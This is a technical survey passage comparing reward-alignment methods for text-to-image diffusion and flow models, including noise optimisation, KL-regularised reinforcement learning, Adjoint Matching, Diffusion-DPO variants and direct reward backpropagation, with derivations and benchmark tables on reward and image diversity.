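Here u_t is the velocity that would lead back to z, and v_ref is the velocity field that turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise. The first term makes noise samples that produce good images more likely and those that produce bad images less likely. The second term substitutes for the KL penalty.

This loss only loosely approximates the objective. A theorem gives the penalty a particular weight at each time t, but NPO uses a constant weight and a separately tuned λ_ref. The theoretical weighting for the likelihood term barely raised the reward, so Shin and colleagues use a different one. The distribution of the trained noise therefore has no known temperature and may not be a reward-tilted distribution.

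On SD-Turbo, NPO raised the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.46 and took 0.15 seconds per image. Best of 32 reached 6.57 and ReNO 6.52, both in about 2.5 seconds. On SANA-Sprint with four steps, Shin and colleagues compared NPO with Flow-GRPO, which fine-tunes the generator itself by reinforcement learning. They also trained both methods to make images that compress to small JPEG files. Diversity in the table is the average perceptual distance (LPIPS) between images for the same prompt.

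| Reward and method | Reward | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic: base | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Aesthetic: Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Aesthetic: NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| File size: base | −0.515 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| File size: Flow-GRPO | −0.111 | −2.00 | 0.11 |
| File size: NPO | −0.185 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

### What a frozen generator protects

With a frozen generator, every output is an image the base model could have made from some noise. This rules out many failures of fine-tuning. When Eyring and colleagues rewarded redness, direct fine-tuning at the usual learning rate soon produced plain red images, while the noise network made red pictures of recognisable objects. With their preference rewards, fine-tuning lowered SANA-Sprint's one-step GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67, while the noise network raised it to 0.75.

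"Could have made" is a weak condition, though, because the Gaussian density is positive everywhere. Even a latent of zeros counts as possible noise, and the generator may turn it into a poor image. The protection therefore depends on how closely the method's latents follow the noise distribution. A frozen generator also can't supply what the base model lacks, a limit that Shin and colleagues acknowledge and that p* shares.

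Freezing the generator does not keep the noise distribution spread out. If the distribution concentrated on one vector, the generator would make the same picture every time, and that picture could be ordinary for the base model. In the file-size experiment, diversity halved from 0.64 to 0.32 and ImageReward fell by two thirds, although the generator never changed. The target distribution itself may account for some of this loss, since plain, similar pictures compress well. Shin and colleagues had no exact samples from p* at a matching temperature, so how much of the loss is mode collapse remains unknown.

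## What does KL-regularised reinforcement learning converge to?

Unlike a noise search, which changes only the starting noise, reinforcement learning draws the starting noise from the usual Gaussian and trains the denoising network. Its objective, average reward minus α times a KL penalty, resembles the one whose optimum is p*. But the two objectives have the same optimum only if the sampler adds the right amount of fresh noise during training, and even then training can end far from that optimum.

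### Denoising as a series of decisions

In the language of reinforcement learning, the state at each step is the prompt, the time and the noisy image x_t, and the action is the next image x_{t−1}. The policy, which is the rule for choosing actions, is the sampler's own random step. This is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ and a mean μ_θ(x_t) that depends on the network's weights θ. The only reward, r(x_0), comes after the last step. The policy gradient is

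∇_θ E[r(x_0)] = E[r(x_0) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

For a Gaussian step, log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. In practice one subtracts an average from the reward, so the update moves each mean towards the sampled x_{t−1} if the final image's reward is above average and away from it if the reward is below average. The method needs the value of the reward but not its gradient.

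DDPO and DPOK introduced this approach for diffusion models in 2023. DDPO's objective, as Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, write it, is the expected reward alone, so it has no temperature and no pull towards the base model. DPOK adds a KL penalty. In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO extended the approach to flow models. Their usual sampler is deterministic, so both methods replace it with an SDE that has the same marginals. DanceGRPO applied this to large and varied sets of prompts. Flow-GRPO includes a KL penalty, although its developers also released a model trained without one. For each prompt it generates a group of images and gives image i the advantage

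A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

which takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient.

### A penalty on paths

The KL penalty in these methods does not compare distributions of images. As Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, flow models don't give reliable densities for finished images. But the divergence between two Gaussian steps with the same σ is simply ‖μ_θ − μ‖²/(2σ²), where μ is the base model's mean. Adding this up over the steps of the tuned model's paths gives the path KL, which splits into two parts:

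path KL = KL(q, p) + E_q[KL between the two models' paths to x_0]

Here q is the tuned model's distribution of images. The last term compares the paths by which the two models reach the same image. It is never negative, so the path KL is at least as large as the KL divergence between the two models' image distributions.

If a sampler could multiply the probability of every base path by exp(r(x_0)/α)/Z, the paths to each image would keep their relative probabilities. The last term would then be zero, and the images would follow p*. But this reweighting would also change the distribution of the starting noise, which training holds fixed.

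To find the optimum under that restriction, treat each starting noise x_T as a separate problem. Let U(x_T) = α log E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_T], with the average over the images that the base sampler makes from x_T. The best joint distribution of noise and image is then

q(x_T, x_0) = p(x_T, x_0) exp((r(x_0) − U(x_T))/α)

Subtracting U(x_T) leaves the probability of each noise unchanged. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) call the error this causes the initial value function bias in *Adjoint Matching*.

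For example, suppose two noises are equally likely, and one always leads to an image with reward 0 and the other to an image with reward 1. At α = 1, the target gives the images weights of 1 and e, or probabilities of 27% and 73%. But each noise leads to only one image, so the sampler has nothing to reweight. U equals the reward for both noises, so r − U is zero and the optimum stays at 50/50.

Randomness in the sampler removes part of the bias. If the two noises lead to the better image 20% and 80% of the time, the target is still 73%. The optimum raises the two shares to 40% and 92%, for an average of 66%. In both cases the bias leaves more variety between modes than p* has, so high diversity after fine-tuning is not evidence that the model has reached the target.

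### The memoryless schedule

Adjoint Matching removes the bias by adding so much noise during sampling that x_0 no longer depends on x_T. U(x_T) is then α log Z for every starting noise, and the optimal images follow p*. For a flow model with straight-line paths, this memoryless noise schedule is

g_t = √(2t/(1 − t))

which is infinite at pure noise and falls to zero at the finished image. In practice, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues offset it slightly to avoid dividing by zero. For diffusion models, it is the noise level of the original random sampler, DDPM. This is also the level that Potaptchik and colleagues used.

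Other schedules can also make the final image independent of the starting noise, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only training with this schedule guarantees the tilted distribution when the user later switches to another sampler, such as the ODE. The network's output determines both the velocity and the score, and after training with a different schedule, the two no longer correspond to the same distribution.

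The released Flow-GRPO models used the noise schedule a√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7, which has the same shape as the memoryless schedule but a quarter of its variance. We can calculate the effect for a one-dimensional Gaussian base distribution and a linear reward, assuming very small steps and perfect training. The random sampler shifts the mean by exactly the right distance, but the ODE with the same trained velocity shifts it by 4/(2 + a²) times that distance. This factor is 1 for the memoryless value a = √2 and 1.6 for a = 0.7, so switching to the ODE would make the tilt too strong.

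### Training with the lean adjoint

Adjoint Matching also replaces the policy gradient with a regression that uses the reward's gradient. Let b be the drift of the base sampler and let the tuned sampler add g_t u(x_t) to it. The path KL is then the average of ½∫‖u‖² dt, and the best u is (g_t/α)∇V_t. To estimate it, the method generates an image with the current sampler, computes a_0 = ∇r(x_0)/α, and carries this gradient back along the path towards the noise:

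a_{t+h} = a_t + h (∇b(x_t))ᵀ a_t

It then trains u to reduce

E[½ ∫ ‖u(x_t) − g_t a_t‖² dt]

while treating the path and a_t as constants. The exact gradient of the control problem contains further terms that involve the derivative of u. They average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them and call the result the lean adjoint. This takes less computation, and they prove that the optimal u is still the only critical point of the loss.

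They tested the method on their own text-to-image flow model, with ImageReward multiplied by λ as the reward. The table gives results on 1,000 test prompts with the ODE sampler. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured in the features of DreamSim, a perceptual similarity model. DRaFT-1 differentiates the reward through only the last denoising step and has no KL term.

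| Method | CLIP score | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 31.64 | 19.71 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

Adjoint Matching achieves about the same rewards as DRaFT-1 with considerably more variety, but its models can't be close to their targets. At λ = 12,500, an ImageReward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an image's odds by e¹²⁵, so the target p* would have almost no variety within a prompt. The trained model kept two thirds of the base model's diversity, probably because training was limited.

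Beltran-Velez and colleagues provide a more informative test because they chose a reward whose target is known. If r(x) is the log of the ratio of the data density to the base model's density, the tilt at α = 1 is the data distribution itself. They estimated this ratio with a classifier that separates real images from generated ones, then trained with Adjoint Matching. The FID of the image model SiT fell from 9.38 to 2.62, so its images moved much closer to the data. The classifier takes only the features of a pretrained vision network as input, so even perfect training would correct only the differences that appear in those features.

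### Other ways round the bias

ELEGANT, an earlier method by Uehara and colleagues, corrects the distribution of the starting noise instead of erasing the noise's influence. It trains a second model to draw x_T from the density proportional to p(x_T) exp(U(x_T)/α). Multiplying this density by the optimal denoising distribution for each noise cancels U and leaves the tilt. In the example with two noises, ELEGANT would draw them 27% and 73% of the time and leave the denoising unchanged, which is another instance of the tilted-noise identity. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that ELEGANT must learn a value function and solve two control problems, while the memoryless schedule requires solving only one.

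Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) return to the deterministic sampler in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, accepting that the result is not the exact tilt. They add a learned push to the ODE's velocity and penalise the size of the push. With a squared penalty, this is the control problem behind FMRG, except that a network learns the solution for all images at once. A starting noise can now lead to a different image if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. But the size of the push depends on how far apart the images are, and that distance has no role in p*.

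In exchange, training avoids the extreme noise at the start of the memoryless schedule and converges much faster. Guo and colleagues also replace the squared penalty with higher powers. With a fourth power, the push grows only as the cube root of the gradient, so it varies less from step to step. They backpropagate the reward gradient through only the last few steps, which cut the time per update on the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2-Klein from 345 to 32 seconds. When only the last steps change, the compositions settled earlier should stay roughly as common as in the base model, whatever their rewards.

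DiffusionNFT, another 2025 method, doesn't use the probabilities of denoising steps. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes DiffusionNFT's update as a contrast based on the noising process. The argument about path KL therefore doesn't establish which distribution the method converges to.

### Why training misses the optimum

Policy-gradient methods learn from images that the current model makes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, write the gradient of the KL-regularised objective as

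E_q[∇_θ log q(x) (r(x) − α log(q(x)/p(x)))]

If a mode becomes too rare, the second term acts as a bonus for producing it again. Suppose watercolours fall from 20% of images under the base model to 0.1% during training. Each watercolour then earns a bonus of α log 200, or about 5.3α, but only 2.4% of 24-image groups contain one. Following the expected gradient would eventually restore the mode, but gradient estimates from sampled groups seldom include this bonus.

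Normalising the advantages divides rewards by the group's standard deviation s. If the penalty weight β is unchanged, this has the same effect as setting the temperature α to βs. Zhang and Liu used β = 0.04 in their training runs, which followed the Flow-GRPO recipe. At the corresponding optimum, a reward advantage of one standard deviation would multiply an image's odds by e²⁵. Because s differs between prompts and shrinks as the images for a prompt become more alike, the tilt gets stronger during training and no single temperature describes the result.

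Clipping introduces a further distortion. Flow-GRPO makes several updates from one batch of images and ignores a sample's gradient once its step probability has changed too much in the direction of the update. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for Gaussian steps, this rule affects decreases in probability more than increases. If the mean of a step with standard deviation σ has moved by a distance d, the logarithm of the probability ratio has mean −d²/(2σ²) and standard deviation d/σ. With d = σ and limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio, 61% of samples fall below the lower limit and only 25% exceed the upper one. The lower limit applies to below-average images, so training loses more of the gradient that steers the model away from bad images than of the gradient that steers it towards good ones. *Flow-DPPO* instead limits the exact KL divergence between the old and new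 steps. This controls how far each update goes, but it is separate from the penalty that keeps the model close to the base.

Without a KL penalty, the stopping time controls the balance between reward and diversity, as the temperature otherwise would. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with DDPO and reported the last checkpoint before over-optimisation. The score had risen from 5.40 to 6.83, while diversity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.48 and ImageReward from 0.90 to 0.27. Longer training would have produced a different balance, and DDPO's objective does not specify when to stop.

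### Adding a reward for diversity

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity both to the objective, which favours a single image at low temperatures, and to training on the model's own samples. Their method, DRIFT (January 2026), makes three changes to group-based training. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which reduces the influence of reward outliers. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding and rewards each image for differing from the rest of its group.

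The diversity bonus in DRIFT changes the optimal policy, although DRIFT claims to prove that it doesn't. By the paper's own formula, the bonus for a complete path adds up to a multiple of the finished image's distance from the others, which amounts to a new term in the reward. DRIFT therefore no longer targets the original tilt, though that isn't a fault if the aim is variety.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, rescaled to between 0 and 1. GARDO is another method designed to preserve diversity, and Nabla-GFlowNet targets the whole tilted distribution.

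| Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.647 | 1.000 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.069 |
| GRPO with KL | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.083 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.090 |
| GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 0.139 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.172 |

Liu and colleagues report that DRIFT's diversity is 3.88% to 81.42% higher "at matched alignment". These figures are its average relative gains over the other reinforcement-learning methods in tables like this one, where the rewards are not matched. DRIFT also has the highest reward, so a matched comparison might well favour it more. The 81.42% gain is in recall, which rose to 0.172, compared with 1 for the base model, so most of the diversity that ordinary GRPO loses is still missing. Liu and colleagues say that they mitigate collapse but do not eliminate it. They concede that, in the zero-temperature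 limit, the optimum is still a single image (the Dirac delta of their title) if one image has the highest reward.

### An uneven tilt

Zhang and Liu's November 2026 study shows how the effect of Flow-GRPO varies between prompts. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training on GenEval, using 553 prompts outside the training set. Under a tilt with one temperature and an all-or-nothing reward, training would multiply the odds of success by the same factor, exp(1/α), for every prompt. But the factors estimated from average success rates are about 3 for colours (71% to 89%), 19 for pairs of objects (50% to 95%) and 80 for spatial relations (16% to 94%). These figures are rough because they come from averages over prompts and the actual reward gives partial credit.

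The results for individual prompts support the same conclusion. The base model failed all 32 attempts on each of 31 relation prompts, yet the trained model solved these prompts 93% of the time, about as often as it solved relation prompts that the base model could already solve. For the other skills, success after training depended much more on success before it. Zhang and Liu attribute the difference to the shared network. If many prompts fail for the same reason, successes on some of them can correct the others. Relations also made up 41% of the training samples. The formula for p* treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict transfer between prompts.

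Within a single prompt, training can only reinforce what its samples contain. If the base model succeeds 5% of the time, 29% of groups of 24 images contain no successes. Training can't widen the search in response, because the network sets only the mean of each step, not the noise. For short steps, this doesn't rule out the optimum, since the exact correction also shifts only the mean. For the five skills other than relations, using the same judge to choose among eight base-model images recovered 90% of the gain.

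The average distance between images generated from the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Any successful method would lose some of this variety, because failed images vary a lot and it produces fewer of them. A model trained without the KL penalty had about the same success rate, but it gave every image a similar pale background and nearly the same composition for each prompt. In this case the penalty barely affected the reward, and it preserved variety that the reward didn't measure.

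### Losses that aim at the whole distribution

Some methods try to match the tilt more directly. Ou and colleagues start from the logarithm of the importance weight,

log w = log p(x) + r(x)/α − log q(x)

If q is the tilted distribution, log w equals log Z for every image, so its variance is zero. VMPO minimises this variance at each denoising step. The minimum is provably the tilted step, whichever distribution the samples come from, provided that it covers the same images. In principle, one could therefore train on samples from the base model and recover a lost mode. But the published algorithm samples from the current model, so its gradient is the same as the KL objective's. It also has to use stand-ins for the rewards of noisy images, and it is exact only if these equal the soft value.

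Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an HPSv2 reward of 0.237 and a diversity of 0.439. GRPO raised the reward to 0.268 and lowered diversity to 0.322. One version of VMPO achieved slightly more reward than GRPO (0.272) and more diversity (0.367). A second version reached a reward of 0.282, but its diversity was only 0.292. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that both GRPO and VMPO are prone to reward hacking.

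GFlowNets are samplers trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a given positive score, which here is p(x) exp(r(x)/α). One of their standard losses, trajectory balance, is the squared difference between log w for a whole path and a learned constant, so it has the same minimum. Using a loss with the right optimum made little difference in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where Nabla-GFlowNet ended with nearly the same reward and diversity as GRPO with a KL penalty.

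In *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025) divide the tilt exp(λr) into N small ones. For a small tilt, the change in the score is approximately λ/N times the gradient of the mean reward under the current model. The method generates images, uses the covariance formula from Kim's analysis to estimate this change from their rewards, and trains the network to output its previous score plus the estimated change. It then repeats this from the new model. Each round has an error of order 1/N², so with perfect training the total error vanishes as N grows. The method needs no reward gradients, but Pachebat and colleagues validated it only on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a linear reward.

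DAV, by Lee and colleagues, alternates between searching for high-reward images, using guidance and importance sampling, and training the model to make those images more likely. The training minimises the KL divergence from the search's distribution to the model's, which heavily penalises leaving out a mode that the search found. But each search tilts the current model rather than the base model, so the tilts accumulate. After k perfect rounds at temperature α, the result would be p(x) exp(k r(x)/α). For the lighthouse prompt, four rounds at α = 1 would give the distribution for α = 0.25, in which 96% of images are woodcuts. The DAV-KL variant adds a penalty for diverging from the original model.

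On the same aesthetic task as DDPO, DAV reached a score of 8.04 with a diversity of 0.53, and DAV-KL reached 6.99 with 0.58. The particle sampler DAS, which doesn't change the model, scored 7.22 and kept the base model's diversity of 0.65. Training on good samples may transfer only part of their quality. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned a model with Adjoint Matching, then trained a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its images with the ordinary denoising loss. The copy's reward levelled off well below the tuned model's.

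## Does preference optimisation aim at the same distribution?

Preference optimisation trains a generator on choices that people have already made between pairs of images. In its basic form, it needs neither a reward model nor new images during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, DPO, for language models. Under ideal conditions, its optimum is exactly p*. But the version for diffusion models adds several approximations, and the usual data fall well short of those conditions.

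### From choices to a loss

DPO assumes the model of choices behind ImageReward, known as the Bradley–Terry model. In short form, image a beats image b with probability S(r(a) − r(b)), where S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

r(x) = α log(p*(x)/p(x)) + α log Z

Z is the same for every image of a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two images:

r(a) − r(b) = α log(p*(a)/p(a)) − α log(p*(b)/p(b))

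At α = 1, for example, the lighthouse target raises woodcuts from 10% to 42.7%, a log ratio of 1.45, and lowers day photographs from 40% to 8.5%, a log ratio of −1.55. The two log ratios differ by 3, which is the true reward gap between woodcuts and day photographs.

The last step is to put a trainable generator q in place of p* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If w is the preferred image and l the rejected one, the loss is

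−E[log S(α log(q(w)/p(w)) − α log(q(l)/p(l)))]

This is ordinary reward-model training, except that α log(q(x)/p(x)) replaces the reward network's output. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this expression can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.

### When the minimiser is the tilted distribution

The loss for a pair, averaged over many people's choices, is lowest when the predicted preference rate equals the true one. If the rates match for all pairs, the reward gaps match too, and q must equal p*. The pairs can come from any generator, unlike the images in policy-gradient training.

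The argument requires that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which excludes cycles such as most people preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The comparisons must also link all the images the base model can make, directly or through other images. The network must be able to represent p*, and training must find the minimum.

If comparisons don't link all the kinds of image, a very bad generator can have the same DPO loss as the target p*. Suppose the lighthouse data compare only day and night photographs. At α = 1, the target makes night photographs 2.04 times as common as day ones. A generator that makes 1% day photographs, 2.04% night photographs and otherwise blank images keeps this ratio, so its loss is the same. The KL penalty in the original objective would rule this generator out, but the DPO loss depends only on ratios between compared images. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference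 Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection and adds that data almost never constrain the optimum enough to make it unique.

The usual training set for preference optimisation of image models, Pick-a-Pic v2, has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that the images come from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The effect of training on images outside this set depends on how the network generalises.

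### From image probabilities to denoising errors

A language model can compute log(q(x)/p(x)) from its word probabilities, but a diffusion model cannot. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore compares whole denoising paths and then replaces their probabilities with denoising errors. The table lists the steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Penalise the path KL instead of the KL between images | Upper bound on the original penalty |
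| Write a path's log-ratio as T times its average over the T steps | Equality |
| Move the average over steps and noisy images outside log S | Upper bound on the loss |
| Add noise to the clean image instead of sampling the tuned model's own paths to it | Approximation |
| Turn each step's log-ratio into a difference of squared errors | Equality for Gaussian steps with the same variance |
| Give every noise level the same weight | Change to the loss |

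Let e_q(x) be the squared error of the tuned network when it predicts the noise added to x, and e_p(x) the base network's error on the same noisy image. The final loss is

−E[log S(−β[(e_q(w) − e_p(w)) − (e_q(l) − e_p(l))])]

The loss falls when training improves denoising of the preferred image relative to the rejected one. The constant β combines α, T and the weight on noise levels. Li and colleagues set it to 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6,000 for SDXL, but because the noise-level weights were changed, these values don't correspond to a known temperature.

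Penalising paths does little harm here because the standard diffusion chain is almost memoryless, but the second bound matters more. If the scaled log-ratio gap is 0 at one step and 2 at another, the loss at the average gap is 0.31, while the average of the two losses is 0.41. These losses are equal only when the gap is the same at every step and for every draw of noise, so minimising the final loss need not give p*, even with perfect data.

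Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, consider the fourth step in the table the main reason that training is inefficient. Their method, SmPO-Diffusion, finds the noisy images by running the deterministic sampler backwards from the clean image, which follows the model's path more closely than adding random noise does.

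Diffusion-DPO soon became a standard tool. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models. Li and colleagues tested the released Diffusion-DPO models on a standard set of prompts and found that ImageReward scores had risen from −0.12 to 0.13 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.67 to 0.96 for SDXL.

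### Unanimous choices and infinite gaps

If 73% of people prefer one image, the implied reward gap is 1. The gap rises to 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and is infinite at 100%. When everyone prefers the same image in a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as q(l)/q(w) approaches zero. This is true at every α, which changes only how quickly the loss falls.

Most pairs of images have only one label, so a choice that would split people 73 to 27 looks unanimous. A network able to memorise every label could increase the gap between the likelihood ratios of the two images without limit, despite the nominal KL weight. A network that has to treat similar pairs alike would average over their conflicting labels and learn moderate gaps. In practice, the strength of the tilt therefore depends on the network's capacity and on when training stops, as well as on α.

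Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant for language models, removes the infinite optimum. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its loss is

(α log(q(w)/p(w)) − α log(q(l)/p(l)) − ½)²

so a single label asks for a log-ratio gap of 1/(2α) and no more. IPO has a different target, however. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives its objective as the average probability of beating a comparison output, minus a KL penalty. The optimum is a tilt whose reward is that win probability, which lies between 0 and 1. If the comparison images for the lighthouse prompt come from the base model, IPO at α = 1 raises woodcuts only from 10% to 14%, compared with 43% under p*.

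SmPO-Diffusion uses PickScore to estimate the probability P that the preferred image wins, then multiplies the log-ratio gap by a constant times 2P − 1. Pairs with P near one half therefore have little effect on training. But for any P above one half, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows, so the smoothing slows the gap's divergence without stopping it.

DMPO, the method of Li and colleagues, has a finite optimum. It treats each label as a preference rate of 1 − δ, which implies a gap of log((1 − δ)/δ), or 4.6 at their usual setting of δ = 0.01. This gap is the same whether the preference is weak or strong. Collecting more labels would not fully correct it, because DMPO's loss averages them differently from DPO's. If people split 73 to 27 on a pair, the optimal gap is (0.73 − 0.27) × 4.6 = 2.1, about twice the Bradley–Terry value.

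### When the preferred image loses probability too

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. If the preferred image becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the loss falls, and the lost probability goes to images outside the pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many papers that observed this displacement of probability in language models.

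Shared network weights can cause this. Similar images have similar gradients, so lowering the rejected image's log-probability tends to lower the preferred image's too. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the preferred and rejected images' log-probabilities, a small training step changes log q(w) in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l. For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 1.5 and their inner product is 1.2, the preferred image's log-probability falls by 0.2 units and the rejected one's by 1.05, so the gap still widens by 0.85. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result for language models, although *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity.

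Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found the corresponding pattern in image models. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps, the denoising errors on preferred and rejected images both rose, even as the gap between them widened as intended. Denoising error is only a proxy for likelihood, but the images also got worse, with oversaturated colours and texture artefacts after long training.

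Their remedy, SDPO, multiplies the rejected image's gradient by

(1 − μ) ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l)

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. In the example above, a factor of 1/1.2 = 0.83 would just stop the preferred image from losing probability. To save computation, Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its weights, and they allow for the mismatch with a safety margin μ. The table shows their results on the HPSv2 test prompts.

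| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.047 | 0.2290 | 0.905 |
| Preferred images only | 0.2168 | 0.662 | 0.2228 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.171 | 0.2288 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.621 | 0.2308 | 1.033 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDPO did about as well as ordinary training on the preferred images alone. This is unsurprising, because the margin used there, μ = 0.9, leaves the rejected image little influence when the two gradients are similar. Training on the preferred images alone probably works well for this model because many of them came from better generators. On SDXL, it made the scores worse, and SDPO scored only slightly better than Diffusion-DPO. SDPO's rescaling protects image quality, but the rescaled update is no longer the gradient of the DPO loss, so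 SDPO loses the link to p*.

### What happens to diversity

Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect Diffusion-DPO to preserve variety. They show that, with many samples from the base model and known rewards, Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises KL(p*, q), which, like DAV's training loss, heavily penalises missing modes. DMPO minimises the reverse, KL(q, p*), which mainly penalises generating images that are unlikely under p*. Both divergences are zero when q = p*, but a network that cannot represent p* will tend to spread out when minimising KL(p*, q) and to drop modes when minimising KL(q, p*).

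In Li and colleagues' two-dimensional test, the desirable points formed two clusters in a ratio of 60 to 40. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. They consider this more accurate alignment, but it is mode collapse if the target includes both clusters. They also say that DMPO makes image models more diverse, but their main comparisons use reward scores and human preferences, which don't measure diversity.

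There is little direct evidence from image models. The clearest comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. To track diversity during training on Pick-a-Pic v2, they measured the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between images made from the same prompt and the variance of the images' DINO features. On both measures, Diffusion-DPO produced less variety than their own method, APO, and the difference grew as training continued. They plot these results without stating the values, and describe the Diffusion-DPO distribution as contracting towards narrow, high-reward modes. Without samples from p* for these human choices, nobody can tell how much of the contraction is correct.

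Wang and colleagues also compared generated images with real photographs from the COCO collection, using 50,000 images for each FID score. FID generally rose during training with Diffusion-DPO and several variants, including SDPO, but fell from about 20 to 16.65 with APO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID responds to both realism and variety, so the rise under Diffusion-DPO can't be attributed to lost diversity alone.

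APO penalises denoising errors more heavily in directions where the base denoiser's output is most sensitive, which Wang and colleagues interpret as directions that lead away from natural images. In a test with data on a circle in 32 dimensions, Diffusion-DPO moved samples towards the preferred half but also pushed many off the circle, while APO kept them close to it. Wang and colleagues attribute the stray samples to Diffusion-DPO's equal treatment of all directions. The lack of comparisons that included points off the circle may also have contributed. On the HPSv2 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, APO reached an ImageReward of 0.69, compared with 0.34 for Diffusion-DPO. However, APO's reweighted errors no longer equal the log-ratios of Gaussian steps, so the method is another departure from the derivation of p*.

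Language models provide some further evidence that preference training reduces variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found that standard methods often raised reward but significantly reduced diversity in creative writing tasks. Its own method, which favours diverse outputs when choosing training pairs, improved both.

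## Where does direct reward backpropagation end up?

Most image rewards are neural networks and therefore differentiable. Direct reward backpropagation generates an image, scores it, and backpropagates the score's gradient through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. It doesn't need preference pairs or noisy policy-gradient estimates. But in its usual form it maximises only the average reward, so the base distribution p has no effect on the optimum, and any variety the trained model keeps is left over from its starting point.

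### From the reward to the weights

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, the simplest version. It runs the whole sampler, scores the finished image x_0, and applies the chain rule. Every step uses the same weights θ, so the gradient is a sum over steps,

∇_θ r(x_0) = Σ_t (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_{x_{t−1}} r(x_0)

The first factor is the direct effect of the weights on one step's output, and the second is the reward gradient backpropagated through all the later steps. A 50-step sampler would normally have to store the intermediate results of 50 network runs. DRaFT stores only the input to each step and recomputes the rest. It also trains LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices added to the frozen weights.

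DRaFT-K keeps only the gradient terms for the last K steps. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues proposed along with ImageReward, stops at a random late step before the image is finished, scores the denoiser's one-step guess of the clean image, and backpropagates through that single prediction. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlignProp, another 2023 method, as also choosing random steps for the gradient.

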